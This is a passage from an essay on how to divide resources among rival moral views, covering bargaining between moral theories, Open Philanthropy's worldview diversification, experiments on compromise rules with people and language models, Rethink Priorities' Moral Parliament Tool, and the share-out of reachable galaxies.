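If the theories bargain over both choices together, they settle on the second row, which follows each theory on the issue that matters most to it. If they bargain over each choice separately, they have nothing to trade, and the formula gives a fair coin toss for each choice. The average value on each theory then falls from 9 to 0, and there is a one in four chance of the third row, which is terrible on both theories. MEC with a fixed common scale avoids this because it selects the second row whether Jenny considers the choices together or separately.

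As with the parliament, settling all of a life's choices at once would solve the problem but is impractical, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think any smaller grouping of choices is arbitrary. Kaczmarek and colleagues reply with a rule they call decisionism, under which a person's options are the plans she can decide on now. Jenny can easily decide on both matters at once, so under this rule she should let the two die and fund work on extinction risk. Kaczmarek and colleagues are cautiously optimistic about the rule, and add that MEC has a similar problem when it normalises the theories' values.

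Decisionism gives a principled boundary, but the advice Jenny gets depends on the order in which she hears the news. If she hears about the donation a week after the trolley has passed, she may already have tossed the first coin.

Lloyd lets representatives sign contracts about later choices. In one example, two equally credible theories have 100 units of money to spend now on D or E, and will have another 100 later for E or F. The first theory values each unit spent on D at 10, E at 2 and F at 1, and the second values them at 1, 2 and 10. If each theory spends half of the money each time, both get a total value of 750. If the second theory lets the first spend all the money now in return for spending all of it later, both get 1,100.

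Lloyd does not think such a contract should still bind a person who has changed her mind. At each choice, she should ask what the theories would have agreed to if she had always had her present credences and evidence, since her old beliefs should not govern her with a "dead hand".

This undermines one of Lloyd's own examples. Two equally credible theories have 100 units to spend now and a 20 per cent chance of 100 more later. By the first theory's standards, the second would spend its half of the later sum terribly. They therefore agree that the second will spend all 100 units now, and that the first will control about 75 of the later units instead of 50. This raises the first theory's expected value from 0 to 35.7, and the second's from 100 to 114.7. But if the money arrives, Lloyd's rule revises the contract as if its arrival had been certain, and the first theory controls only 55 units.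 It has given up its whole share of the current units to gain 5 later ones instead of about 25. Its expected value under the rule is −32.9, which is worse than having no contract.

### Why ownership should follow credence

Critics can object that the marketplace is circular, because it starts by dividing Jane's money in proportion to her credences, when she wanted to know whether to divide it that way. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's formula at least derives the 60/40 split from linear values and a disagreement point. But using credences as exponents is also an assumption, and the disagreement point was chosen for the results it gives.

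Lloyd defends the approach by comparing moral uncertainty with scarcity. Societies can handle scarcity by giving everyone a fair share of property and letting them trade until no further mutual gain is possible, so a similar system might serve a morally uncertain person. The analogy supports trade between theories more than it supports their initial endowments, because an economy can start from any distribution of property, and a theory has no claim to a fair share. Kaczmarek and colleagues acknowledge that their approach was inspired by the intuition in favour of proportional giving. Someone who does not share that intuition, and thinks that Jane should give everything to deworming, will find little reason in the marketplace approach to change her mind.

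The objection is much weaker for the three groups, because they agreed on shares of 50, 30 and 20 per cent before choosing a procedure. Each group therefore already owns the share it bargains with.

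## Worldview diversification in philanthropy

The funder Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025, has spent a decade dividing its money among rival worldviews. It began as a partnership between GiveWell, which looks for charities that save or improve the most lives per dollar, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The funder says in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that it has distributed more than $4 billion.

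Open Philanthropy practises worldview diversification, which means putting substantial resources behind several worldviews at once instead of only the one that looks best. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky explained the reasons in *Worldview Diversification* (2016). He defines a worldview as a set of highly debatable beliefs that favour a certain kind of giving, so it can include beliefs about facts and methods as well as values.

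His main example compares malaria nets with campaigns to free hens from cages. GiveWell estimated at the time that the Against Malaria Foundation could prevent the loss of a year of human life for about $100 by distributing nets. Open Philanthropy estimated that the campaigns spared more than 200 hens from cages per dollar. If each hen's life is 25 per cent better for two years, a dollar buys the equivalent of 200 × 2 × 0.25 = 100 years of hen life. Someone who values a hen's year as highly as a human's will conclude that the campaigns do 10,000 times as much good per dollar. If a hen's year is worth a hundredth of a human's, the ratio is still 100, and if hens do not matter, the campaigns do no good. The two causes are roughly equal only within a narrow range of values for a hen's year.

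This is also the case against dividing the money, because an advantage of 10,000 to 1 would justify giving everything to the hens even at 1 per cent credence. Investors diversify to avoid ruin, but a funder that achieves nothing does not go bankrupt, and Karnofsky says Open Philanthropy aims to be neutral about risk. He therefore needs a reason other than caution for dividing the money.

### Karnofsky's case for dividing

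His argument starts from deep uncertainty. He thinks any of the leading worldviews might turn out to be the best one to act on if he reasoned better about the information he already has, partly because intelligent people who know the arguments for each still reject it. Overall, he regards their expected values as roughly similar, despite calculations like the one about hens. His argument depends heavily on this judgment, which he admits he finds hard to model formally.

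The next consideration is diminishing returns. Karnofsky guesses that in fields such as farm animal welfare or AI risk, ten times as much money would do only about twice as much good. Suppose a funder has ten units of money and ten worldviews, one of which is five times as good as each of the others. One unit spent on any of the other nine does 1 unit of good.

| Division | Good done |
|---|---|
| All ten units to the best worldview | 5 × 2 = 10 |
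| One unit to each | 5 + 9 = 14 |
| 53% to the best, about 5% to each of the others | 15.7 |

Karnofsky compares the first two rows. The third row shows the best possible division if returns follow the same curve at every scale, based on the earlier reasoning that shares depend on how fast returns diminish. The argument therefore supports an unequal division. It weakens quickly as the gap between worldviews grows. If one of two worldviews has a hundredfold advantage, the other would get about 0.14 per cent. Karnofsky accepts that diminishing returns cannot make up for differences of several orders of magnitude, so the argument depends on his judgement that the worldviews are close.

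He also imagines the worldviews as people with different values who make an agreement behind a veil of ignorance, before they know how much money each will have. They might agree that anyone who becomes vastly richer than the rest must put some money into everyone's favourite cause. Suppose ten people each have an equal chance of getting all ten units of money. Without the agreement, each has a one in ten chance of achieving 2 units of good for their cause, an expected value of 0.2. With it, every cause is sure to get 1 unit of good. All ten would therefore agree beforehand, even though whoever gets the money then achieves only half as much for their own cause as they could have.

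This argument assumes diminishing returns, though it doesn't require a common scale. If value rises in direct proportion to resources, swapping a chance of everything for a sure share gains nothing. Karnofsky says cash transfers to poor people show little sign of diminishing returns, so someone who favours them would gain nothing by agreeing to the swap.

Karnofsky's remaining reasons are practical. A foundation with experienced staff in several fields can move quickly if its opinions change, and this option value grows over time. It can also advise donors who hold different worldviews, and if it backs ten long shots, it has a better chance of learning whether its judgement is good. These benefits justify hiring a few people and building expertise in each field, but they do little to show whether a field should get 5 or 50 per cent of the money. He does not recommend diversification to someone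 who gives $100,000 a year.

### Buckets of capital

In 2016 Open Philanthropy had no method for deciding how to divide its money. It funded each cause until returns seemed to fall sharply or the money would clearly do more elsewhere. In a 2018 update, it proposed dividing its capital into buckets, each with its own standard for judging grants. The leading worldviews were a long-termist one, which places very high value on the long-term future, and two that consider nearer-term benefits, one counting animals and one counting only humans.

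Applying a single standard to all grants, though simpler, gives results that depend on the choice of unit. Suppose the funder has 10 per cent credence that helping a hen is worth 1 per cent as much as helping a human, and 90 per cent credence that it is worth nothing. If the unit is a human life improved, a hen is worth 0.1 per cent of a human on average, which is enough to direct most near-term money to hens. If the unit is a hen's life improved, a human is worth 100 hens on one view and an astronomical number on the other, so the money goes to humans. The director faced the same problem when choosing between Near and Far as the basis for comparing her three views.

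A funder using a single standard would also reject some remarkable opportunities. In the update's example, work for hens does 2,500 times as much good per dollar as the usual human charities. The funder would turn down a grant 1,000 times better than those charities, perhaps for treating a rare disease, because it is less than half as good as the work for hens. Open Philanthropy thought there was a strong intuitive case for funding such a grant anyway, and a bucket for human causes would allow it.

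The size of each bucket was to depend mainly on credence, the probability that the funder would endorse the worldview after long reflection. Worldviews with more at stake could get extra, though not as much as expected value alone would imply. The buckets could also make deals. For example, the long-termist bucket might grow if the risk of civilisation collapsing within a century rose above an agreed level, and shrink if it fell below another. The update extended this idea to "fairness agreements", deals that the worldviews would have made before anyone had studied the risks.

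Open Philanthropy expected to recommend at least half of all available capital for long-termist work and about 10 per cent for "straightforward charity", meaning evidence-backed help for people in need. It also expected to spend at least $50 million a year each on policy and scientific research, partly to keep expertise in those fields. Staff would make recommendations, but the donors behind Good Ventures would decide.

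### What the funder does now

Coefficient Giving still describes its approach as worldview diversification. Its late-2025 explainer, *Worldview Diversification*, names four worldviews: global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and an animal-inclusive view. Coefficient Giving's main argument for this approach is now that these worldviews have no common scale, while diminishing returns have become a supporting argument. It generally divides money according to how credible it finds each worldview, and says it has no precise formula.

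In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger writes that the organisation has tried to equalise marginal returns "within and sometimes across cause areas". This is compatible with the explainer, because two causes within the same worldview can share a measure of good. Equalising returns across worldviews would require the common scale questioned in the explainer. Berger adds that some budget choices between worldviews are still zero-sum.

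According to his letter, the money directed in 2025 totaled more than $1 billion, including over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures. Technical AI safety research received $157 million, up from $46 million in 2024. Coefficient Giving's *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026) reports over $400 million for people and farm animals combined.

The division changed sharply in 2026. In December 2025 the funder had committed $175 million to GiveWell's recommendations for 2026. In July it raised this to $1 billion, which Coefficient Giving described as a "one-off surge". That is more than twice the $418 million in grants that GiveWell made from all its donors in 2025 (GiveWell, *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment*, 2026). In November the funder committed another $3.5 billion for 2027 and 2028, bringing the three-year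 total to $4.5 billion (Reid, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*, 2026).

Forbes India's *Change agents* estimated in late 2025 that Moskovitz had about $11 billion left and Good Ventures about $10 billion. The $4.5 billion is about a fifth of that total, or twice the proportion planned for straightforward charity in 2018, though the comparison is rough because the fortune keeps growing. Forbes India also reports that global health has received the largest share of the couple's giving so far. This is consistent with the 2018 plan to give long-termist work at least half, since the plan covered all the capital and most of it is still unspent. However, the funder has yet to carry out the largest part of that plan.

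Reid explains the increase by saying that other donors will probably give much more to global health programmes in the coming years, so it makes sense to spend sooner. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* (2026) describes the increase as a temporary surge that will smooth funding over time and build organisations able to use the later money well. Nothing in these announcements suggests that the funder has become more confident in the global health worldview.

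### Exchange rates that shift

In *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* (2023), Sempere objected to giving each cause a fixed sum every year. When a funder chooses not to move money between two causes, its choice implies a range for their relative value. In his example, the funder prefers 10 units of good in a green cause to 2 in a red one, and 3 red units to 5 green ones, so a green unit must be worth between 0.2 and 0.6 red units. If the quality of grants changes the next year but the budgets do not, the funder's choices can imply a range that does not overlap with the first.

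Suppose a funder gives a health bucket and an animal bucket $10 million each per year. The table shows how much more or less good each bucket would do with $1 million more or less, measured in its own units.

| Bucket | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Health | 12 | 6 |
| Animals | 4 | 9 |

No single exchange rate between animal units and health units fits both of the funder's choices. In the first year, the funder leaves $1 million with animals and so chooses 4 animal units over 12 health units, which implies that an animal unit is worth at least 3 health units. In the second year, the funder leaves $1 million with health and so chooses 6 health units over 9 animal units, which implies that an animal unit is worth at most two-thirds of a health unit.

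The inconsistency leaves both worldviews worse off. If the funder moves $1 million from animals to health in the first year and back in the second, health gains 12 − 6 = 6 units and animals gain 9 − 4 = 5. The three groups wasted value in the same way when they split Near and Far uniformly. If those regions were two years of grants, Expansion and Home would both gain by swapping years.

Without trading, each bucket can simply move its own money between years. For example, the health bucket could spend $11 million and then $9 million, while the animal bucket does the reverse. If each bucket's last dollar does the same good every year by that bucket's own standard, the implied exchange rate also stays constant. Sempere's objection therefore applies more to fixed annual budgets than to fixed stocks of capital, and he presents it as a flaw in the simple version of worldview diversification.

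The 2018 plan split the money for straightforward charity in half. One half was to be 5 per cent of each year's total giving, regardless of the opportunities that year. The other was a stock of money that GiveWell could spend when it would do the most good. If Reid's forecast is right, the recent surge in health funding also moves money to years when it will achieve more. But Open Philanthropy wanted steady budgets because staff and grantees find it hard to plan around large swings, and steadiness may be worth some inconsistency.

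### Lending between buckets

A bucket that runs out of money, or whose needs depend on events, has to borrow because moving its own money between years is not enough. In the example, suppose health borrows $1 million from animals in the first year and repays *r* million in the second. Health gains 12 − 6*r* units and animals gain 9*r* − 4, so both benefit from any repayment between about $0.44 million and $2 million. Bargaining has to settle the amount within that range, as it does when theories trade from proportional endowments.

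Sempere thinks the exchange rates in such trades will depend on arbitrary things, such as who negotiates better. He would prefer the funder to estimate the relative value of work in different causes and equalise returns across all of them. He estimates that better estimates would cost under $10 million, which is small for a foundation with tens of billions, though he says he works for an organisation that does such research.

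To agree on the loan in the example, the health bucket's manager had to know only that its grants would be twice as good in the first year, and the animal bucket's manager only that its grants would be better in the second. Neither had to compare people with hens. A common exchange rate would help decide how large the buckets should be, which is the question the worldviews disagree on. Managers sometimes cannot compare even their own grants across years, and then they cannot set terms for a loan. Sempere, for example, considers estimation very rudimentary in speculative work on the long-term future.

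Lending also requires someone with the authority to refuse a bad deal on a worldview's behalf, a written record of debts, and a rule for what happens if the funder loses confidence in a worldview that is owed money. A recent transfer between causes shows why the record matters. In *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026), Against Malaria Foundation announces that proceeds from those investments will go to malaria nets. If this were a loan or a trade, the AI and biosecurity buckets would be due something in return, and the funder would need to record what they were owed.

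### Dividing out of caution

There is also a statistical argument for splitting money between causes, and it does not depend on diminishing returns. Suppose a dollar given to cause A does between 0 and 30 units of good, a dollar given to cause B does between 0 and 10, and the funder knows nothing more. Regret is the difference between what the funder achieves and what it could have achieved with full information. If it gives a fraction *x* to A, its regret per dollar is at worst 30(1 − *x*), when A turns out excellent and B useless, or 10*x* in the opposite case. The larger of these is smallest when they are equal:

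30(1 − *x*) = 10*x*, so *x* = 0.75.

The funder gives 75 per cent to A, which limits its regret to 7.5 units, compared with a possible 10 if it gave everything to A. In general, each cause's share is proportional to its highest possible value, as long as its lowest possible value is zero.

Those upper limits are mostly guesses, and the division depends heavily on them. If someone argues that A might do 300 units of good, A's share rises to 97 per cent, even if almost nobody believes the argument. This brings back a form of fanaticism, because the rule ignores how probable the extreme case is.

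Risk aversion can also support the same conclusion. Suppose each cause has an independent, even chance of reaching its original upper limit and otherwise achieves nothing. A funder that values results by the square root of the total good would give A about 89 per cent. However, the people the funder hopes to help might object to its caution. Suppose it can either take a 60 per cent chance of helping two people or toss a coin to decide which one of them to help for certain. Both people prefer the gamble, which gives each of them a 60 per cent chance of being helped instead of 50. A funder following the square-root rule would choose the sure thing, because 0.6 × √2 is about 0.85, which is less than 1. A funder that claims to be neutral about risk, as this one does, also cannot use the argument.

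### Redrawing the worldviews

The boundaries between worldviews also affect where the money goes. The human-only, near-term bucket is hard to justify on philosophical grounds. Concern for those alive now does not explain why hens should be left out, and many people who support malaria nets care about future generations too. A funder could group its causes by different principles:

- reducing suffering, whether in animals or humans;
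- reliably increasing what humanity can do, through health, education and growth;
- long shots with enormous potential, such as preventing extinction.

Malaria nets would then belong to the second group, because healthy children grow up to support their families and communities. The groups would differ mainly on how far to trust explicit estimates of expected value, and on how the wider effects of improving human lives compare with the direct relief of suffering.

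The change would alter some grants. Pain relief for people near death has few lasting effects, so it would have to compete for funding with work to help hens. Education would compete more strongly with health. The funder might even favour people with better economic prospects over the poorest, which most supporters of global health would reject, though this may seldom happen because saving a life costs so much less in poor countries. A more serious problem is that many people fund malaria nets because they think saving a child is good in itself, whatever she later contributes, and none of the new groups represents that view. Coefficient Giving's present list has already moved partly in this direction, since it describes the global health worldview partly by its preference for evidence and measurable results.

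If the funder divides its money equally among worldviews, any redrawing can also change the shares, just as Home gained by registering as two views.

Another criticism is that worldviews combine moral beliefs with empirical ones. Suppose two experts want to save as many children as possible but disagree about which of two programmes works. The funder thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that it is the first and a 30 per cent chance that it is the second. The one that works would do 10 units of good with the whole budget. If returns do not diminish, funding only the first gives an expected 7 units, while splitting the budget 70/30 gives 0.7 × 7 + 0.3 × 3 = 5.8. The split saves fewer children on average, and no rival set of values gains anything in exchange. A trial could also show which programme works, but not how much a hen's suffering matters.

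The 2018 update recognised part of this distinction, stating that someone who excludes animals because they may not be conscious should handle that doubt with ordinary probabilities, not a separate bucket. But some disagreements do not fall clearly on either side. A person who distrusts speculative estimates of the far future will not be persuaded by an expected-value calculation that relies on them. She is disputing the method, and a separate bucket is one way to avoid prejudging that dispute.

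### A procedure and its warning signs

A funder that wants to divide its money among worldviews could proceed as follows.

1. Sort its disagreements. It handles questions of fact by research and expected value within each bucket, and keeps separate buckets for differences of value or method that evidence is unlikely to resolve.
2. Set each worldview's share of the total capital, not of each year's budget, and record the reasons.
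3. Put someone in charge of each bucket who can defend its worldview and refuse a bad trade.
4. Let each bucket save or spend early, so that its last dollar does about the same good every year by its own standard.
5. Once a year, compare the best grants that each bucket had to turn down with the weakest that it made, and arrange loans where both sides gain.
6. Review the shares on fixed dates, after agreeing what happens to outstanding debts if credences change.

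If a bucket is making grants that its own staff rejected as too weak a year earlier, it is probably spending money that would do more good in another year. A share that grows because someone renamed or subdivided a worldview suggests a fault in how the funder counts worldviews. If shares drift and nobody can point to a change in credence, a change in opportunities or a recorded trade, internal politics may be setting them. The funder should also check whether one bucket keeps lending without being repaid, because that worldview then receives less than its nominal share.

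## Trials with people and with software

Philosophers, unlike Coefficient Giving, have proposed precise formulas for dividing resources among worldviews, but they usually test them on their own examples and judge the results by their own intuitions. In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) instead asked members of the public for their judgments, comparing a utilitarian sum, which adds up the benefits to each group, with the Nash product, which multiplies them. Both rules give larger groups more weight.

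### Which compromise people choose

Participants imagined that their local health department wanted feedback on three proposals, each affecting three groups of 33 people. The proposals could cut waiting times, travel times or the cost of a medical visit, or lengthen people's lives. Participants had to pick the "best compromise". In one scenario, two of the proposals lowered the average cost of a visit by these dollar amounts.

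| Proposal | First group | Second group | Third group | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven | 1 | 101 | 101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Even | 51 | 51 | 51 | 153 | 132,651 |

The sum favours the uneven proposal, while the product favours the even one. In the main set of scenarios, every benefit was 1, 51 or 101. The two rules disagreed in 162 of the 19,657 scenarios that fit this pattern. Moore and colleagues tested 18 of those 162 with each of the four kinds of benefit. Three people answered each version, which gave 216 answers per condition.

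The conditions differed in which charts participants saw. One chart showed each proposal as an area that matched the sum, and another showed it as a box whose volume matched the product. Some participants saw both charts and some saw neither, with 102 people in each condition.

| Charts shown | Chose the product's proposal | Chose the sum's proposal | Chose the third | Chose the joint favourite when the rules agreed |
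|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 76% | 12% | 12% | 73% |
| Volume | 67% | 18% | 15% | 64% |
| Both | 73% | 11% | 16% | 76% |
| None | 54% | 17% | 29% | 42% |

Guessing would put each figure near 33 per cent. People preferred the product's proposal in every condition, even when they saw the chart designed to favour the sum. The last row is less reliable than the others. Without a chart, only 42 per cent chose the proposal that both rules favoured, so many of these participants probably struggled with the numbers. People also preferred the product's proposal in scenarios with benefits drawn at random from 1 to 101.

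A preference for equal shares could explain much of this. When the only possible benefits are 1, 51 and 101, the two rules strictly disagree only when the choice is between giving all three groups 51 and giving two groups 101 and the third 1. A participant who always chose the equal division would therefore look like a supporter of the Nash product.

Moore and colleagues tested this explanation with a rule that adds up the benefits and subtracts a penalty for inequality. They varied the penalty from zero to the point where only inequality counted. Whenever this rule and the product gave different answers, people preferred the product's. At two penalty sizes the answers never differed, so the experiment could not separate the rules there. People also preferred the product to maximin, the rule that makes the worst-off group as well off as possible. These comparisons make a simple taste for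 equality a less likely explanation, though people may still use a shortcut that usually gives the same answer as multiplying.

The three-view example involves a similar choice, between the division that gives the groups 90, 80 and 0 points and the market division, which gives them 75, 60 and 20. The experiment suggests that most outsiders would choose the second. But the experiment's groups were all the same size, so it offers no evidence about how people weigh unequal shares. It also measured every benefit in dollars, minutes, days or years, so participants never had to decide how to convert one group's units into another's. The word "compromise" may also have steered participants away from proposals that left a group with almost nothing.

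The participants, all adults in the United States, were judging for other people and had no stake in the outcome. Preservation's members may not see a compromise as half a success if it lets miners work a moon they think nobody should touch. The study also involved no bargaining, so it cannot show whether communities would report their values honestly or keep an agreement they disliked. Its results would be more useful to an arbitrator who wants a division that impartial people will accept, at least when the benefits are easy to measure.

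The choice between the two rules may also matter less often than the experiment suggests. Moore and colleagues applied both to three existing collections of moral judgements. The rules gave different answers in about 1.5 per cent of 98,694 cases in a collection of everyday dilemmas, and in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases in the other two. Most of these cases offered only a few options. A budget can be split in countless ways, so there is far more room for the rules to give different answers.

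### Language models on the same task

Moore and colleagues gave the scenarios to language models, with written descriptions of the calculations instead of charts. When the rules disagreed, a 2023 version of GPT-4 favoured the product even more strongly than people did. But when the rules agreed in the main scenarios, it chose the option they agreed on more often than chance only if the prompt described the product. With randomly drawn benefits, it beat chance under every prompt. Claude 3 performed similarly, and smaller models' choices were closer to chance. All these models are several generations old, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

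*Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023) used maximising expected choiceworthiness (MEC) to combine the outputs of software models based on three ethical theories, and found that the results matched common-sense morality "to some extent". Agreement with common sense is a weak test of a method for people who are unsure which morality is right, since common-sense morality is one of the views in dispute.

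*Moral Parliament Tool for Allocating Healthcare Resources*, by Clatterbuck, Fischer and colleagues, describes a 2019 project by Lee and colleagues on how a food bank should distribute its food. Participants chose between pairs of options, software used those choices to infer a model of each person's values, and the models voted by the Borda rule. Participants could also write explicit rules to represent themselves, but the inferred models predicted their later choices better, and participants preferred them. People may not describe their own values accurately, so this result is a warning for any procedure that starts by asking groups to state their values in numbers.

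### The Moral Parliament Tool

The research organisation Rethink Priorities built its Moral Parliament Tool for donors who are unsure which moral view is right. A user starts by choosing some worldviews. The tool represents each one as an attitude to risk and weights from 0 to 1 for things such as the welfare of shrimp, the interests of future people and the value of justice. The Kantian worldview, for example, gives full weight to humans and none to animals, and it gives weight to justice but not to pleasure or pain.

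The user then picks from 19 invented projects, such as treating tuberculosis or preventing pandemics. Each project has a scale, which is the good it would probably do if it succeeded and one valued everything it did. It also has a list of who would benefit, and chances of failing or backfiring. The tool combines these figures with the weights to calculate each project's value on each worldview. Finally, the user assigns delegates by credence and chooses a rule for dividing the budget.

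The rules include My Favourite Theory, MEC, approval voting, the moral marketplace, Nash bargaining, maximin and ranked-choice voting. Maximin here selects the budget whose lowest score under any worldview is highest. Ranked-choice voting eliminates the weakest project and transfers its votes until one project has a majority.

Rethink Priorities used the tool to model the effective altruism movement, whose members look for the most effective ways to do good. It based the delegates on a 2019 survey in which about two-thirds of respondents identified as utilitarians. The parliament could fund nine projects, three each in global health, animal welfare and global catastrophic risks. Clatterbuck and colleagues ran a separate version with six equally represented worldviews and five projects for fighting COVID-19.

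| Rule | Nine charity projects | Five COVID-19 projects |
|---|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory | Mainly catastrophic risks | No answer, because the worldviews tie |
| MEC | Shrimp welfare and AI risk | Vaccine research only |
| Approval voting | Something from every cause area | Vaccine research and outreach |
| Moral marketplace | The widest spread, along with Nash bargaining | Several projects, but not mask enforcement |

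In the COVID-19 case, MEC gives the whole budget to vaccine research because two of the six worldviews favour it so strongly. Maximin spreads the money almost evenly. Only half the delegates support the budget that wins the approval vote.

*We Should Be More Uncertain About Cause Prioritization Based on Philosophical Arguments* (Davis, 2025) reports a more systematic test of the tool. In some runs, Davis, who heads Rethink Priorities, gave every theory equal credence and changed only the rule for combining them. Depending on the rule, the same credences could send at least 75 per cent of the money to global health, to animal welfare or to catastrophic risks. A donor deciding whether to give a theory 20 or 25 per cent credence might therefore make better use of the time by choosing a rule.

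The Borda result also depends on which projects are on the list. When Davis added a tenth project, on reducing the worst methods of pest control, the result changed substantially. A project's Borda score rises with each project ranked below it. If some worldviews rank the new project below existing project A but above existing project B, and the rest rank it below both, A gains on B even though no worldview has changed its ranking of the two.

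Some results come from the way the tool turns moral views into numbers. In the healthcare version, the Utilitarian weights benefits at 1 for adults, 0.42 for children and 0.13 for the elderly, figures that many utilitarians would reject. The tool treats an absolute ban on violating rights as a subtraction from a project's score, which enough benefits can outweigh. Clatterbuck and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not represent such views properly. A deontologist could reasonably reject the tool's budget whichever rule was used to produce it.

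### Chickens, fish, shrimp and insects

A smaller case shows more clearly how the rules produce different answers. A charity must divide its money among four kinds of farmed animal. Each value in the table is the number of animals that $1 million would help, multiplied by the moral weight of each animal compared with a human. One set of weights is based on several kinds of evidence about animals' experiences, and the other only on features of their nervous systems, such as the number of neurons.

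| Animal | Number helped | Value on the broad weights | Value on the neural weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chickens | 50 million | 23 million | 1.85 million |
| Fish | 5 million | 1.7 million | 4,200 |
| Shrimp | 1.5 billion | 300 million | 1.32 million |
| Insects | 1 billion | 200 million | 0.57 million |

The tool also adjusts for the chance that a project fails and the chance that a species feels nothing. Users can then give equal numbers of delegates to worldviews that combine these weights with different attitudes to risk. Shrimp win under both the Borda rule and ranked-choice voting. The moral marketplace, with diminishing returns, spreads the money across all four. Bargaining from that split moves the money for fish to the other three, because fish come last on both sets of weights.

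Maximin gives everything to chickens. Judging by the table, this is because the neural weights lower the value of every option, so a worldview that uses them is always the least satisfied, and maximin in effect follows its preference. Maximin can therefore favor the view with the smallest numbers, the reverse of MEC, which is no less arbitrary if the views have no common scale.

### From simulation to spending

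In May 2026 Rethink Priorities began using a related model to distribute real donations. The organisation's *How the Donor Compass model works* illustrates it with a donor who has $10 million and is choosing between GiveWell and Sentinel Bio, a fund that works to prevent biological catastrophes. The donor has 20 per cent credence in a risk-neutral view, which takes every estimate at face value, and 80 per cent in a sceptical view, which discounts the most optimistic 2.5 per cent of outcomes. Both views count only humans, including future generations.

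| Fund | Score on the risk-neutral view | Score on the sceptical view | Credence-weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel Bio | 1.12 × 10³¹ | −5.18 × 10²⁹ | 1.83 × 10³⁰ |
| GiveWell | 20,024 | 19,796 | 19,842 |

If each view controls a share equal to its credence, GiveWell gets $8 million and Sentinel Bio gets $2 million. MEC gives all $10 million to Sentinel Bio. It would switch to GiveWell only if credence in the risk-neutral view fell below about 4.4 per cent, because the sceptical view's negative score would then outweigh the risk-neutral view's positive one. The two views have the same moral weights, so they disagree only because they treat unlikely outcomes differently.

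According to Rethink Priorities' *Methodology*, the model for its Cross-Cause Fund allocates the whole budget separately under each of six rules. It then averages the six budgets, weighting each by the organisation's credence in that rule. If the donor in the example had 30 per cent credence in MEC and 70 per cent in proportional shares, the average would be $4.4 million for Sentinel Bio and $5.6 million for GiveWell.

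Averaging prevents any single rule from determining the whole budget, but it is also a rule, in effect a moral marketplace with methods in place of theories. Someone who favours MEC could ask why we shouldn't choose among the methods by expected value. The organisation advises against giving any one method more than half of one's credence. This is sensible because the subject is so young, but the organisation has no neutral way to set the weights.

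The fund's recommended split draws on 14 worldviews. Rethink Priorities explained at the launch that the split assumes a budget of $200 million. Webster reports in *Cross-Cause Fund* that the first round distributed more than $700,000 according to that split. The assumed budget is nearly 300 times larger, so the split is probably more varied than one calculated for the first round alone. In Rethink Priorities' example, under a single risk-neutral view, all of a $10 million budget goes to Sentinel Bio, but 40 per cent of a $100 million budget goes to work on nuclear risks, because returns diminish as each fund receives more.

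## Applying the procedures to the reachable universe

The budgets in these trials ran to millions of dollars, whereas the three groups in the running example are dividing galaxies. Ord (2021) calculates in *The Edges of Our Universe* that a light signal leaving Earth today could eventually reach about 20 billion galaxies. These contain between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars and make up less than 5 per cent of observable galaxies. The expansion of space has already put the rest out of reach, and about three more galaxies become unreachable every year. Freethink's *94% of the universe’s galaxies are permanently beyond our reach* puts the reachable fraction at 6 per cent and the yearly loss at about 160 billion stars, or one large galaxy. On Ord's figure, shares of 50, 30 and 20 per cent would be 10, 6 and 4 billion galaxies.

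Ord estimates that waiting a million years would put about 0.02 per cent of the reachable galaxies out of reach, and waiting a billion years about 20 per cent. After some 150 billion years, travellers could reach only the Milky Way and the 54 galaxies bound to it by gravity. The groups can therefore negotiate for a long time without losing much. Losing 1 per cent takes 50 million years, so people with linear views who don't mind when value arrives should be willing to wait that long for a procedure that improves the result by more than 1 per cent.

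Speed makes a much bigger difference. Ships that average a tenth of the speed of light can go only a tenth as far, so they can reach only a thousandth of the volume, or about 20 million galaxies.

All these figures assume that dark energy, which drives the accelerating expansion, keeps a constant density. Measurements by the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which maps galaxies, have cast some doubt on this. According to *Dark Energy in the DESI Era* (2026), the measurements appear to conflict with constant dark energy when combined with other data, but systematic errors remain a possible explanation. *Intertwined Constraints in Extended Cosmologies* (2026) reports that no single dataset accounts for the signal, though its strength varies with the data used. In *On the potential for inhomogeneities to mimic an evolving dark energy*, Macpherson and Valogiannis (2026) simulated 20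 observers in a universe where dark energy is constant on average, and one would have inferred values consistent with DESI's.

If dark energy weakens only a little, Ord expects roughly the same limits. If it fades enough, the number of reachable galaxies has no limit, and if it strengthens, the expansion could eventually tear atoms apart. In *Quintessence and phantoms in light of DESI 2025*, Gialamas, Hütsi and colleagues (2025) fit a model in which the universe may ultimately collapse. Because the total is so uncertain, the groups would do better to agree on fractions of it than on a list of galaxies.

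### How the textbook assumptions hold up

Cake-cutting requires goods that the parties can cut anywhere, and a supply of 20 billion galaxies nearly meets that requirement. The natural unit may be larger than a galaxy, because gravity will hold each cluster together long after other galaxies have moved out of contact. If the holders of two views split a cluster, they would be neighbours for trillions of years. But even if every unit were as big as the Virgo cluster, which has about 1,000 galaxies, there would be 20 million units to share out. Single objects such as Earth and Mars would still be hard to divide this way.

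Values may not be additive, meaning that a set of galaxies may be worth more or less than the sum of their separate values. This threatens fairness when the galaxies are worth more together. A view with diminishing returns gets more than its share of the value from its share of the galaxies, but Tomasik's agent who wants one enormous happy brain gets less. No division can give two such agents half of the value each, though a lottery can do so in expectation. The problem is milder for a group that wants its settlements to stay in touch, and so values a compact region more than the same number of scattered galaxies.

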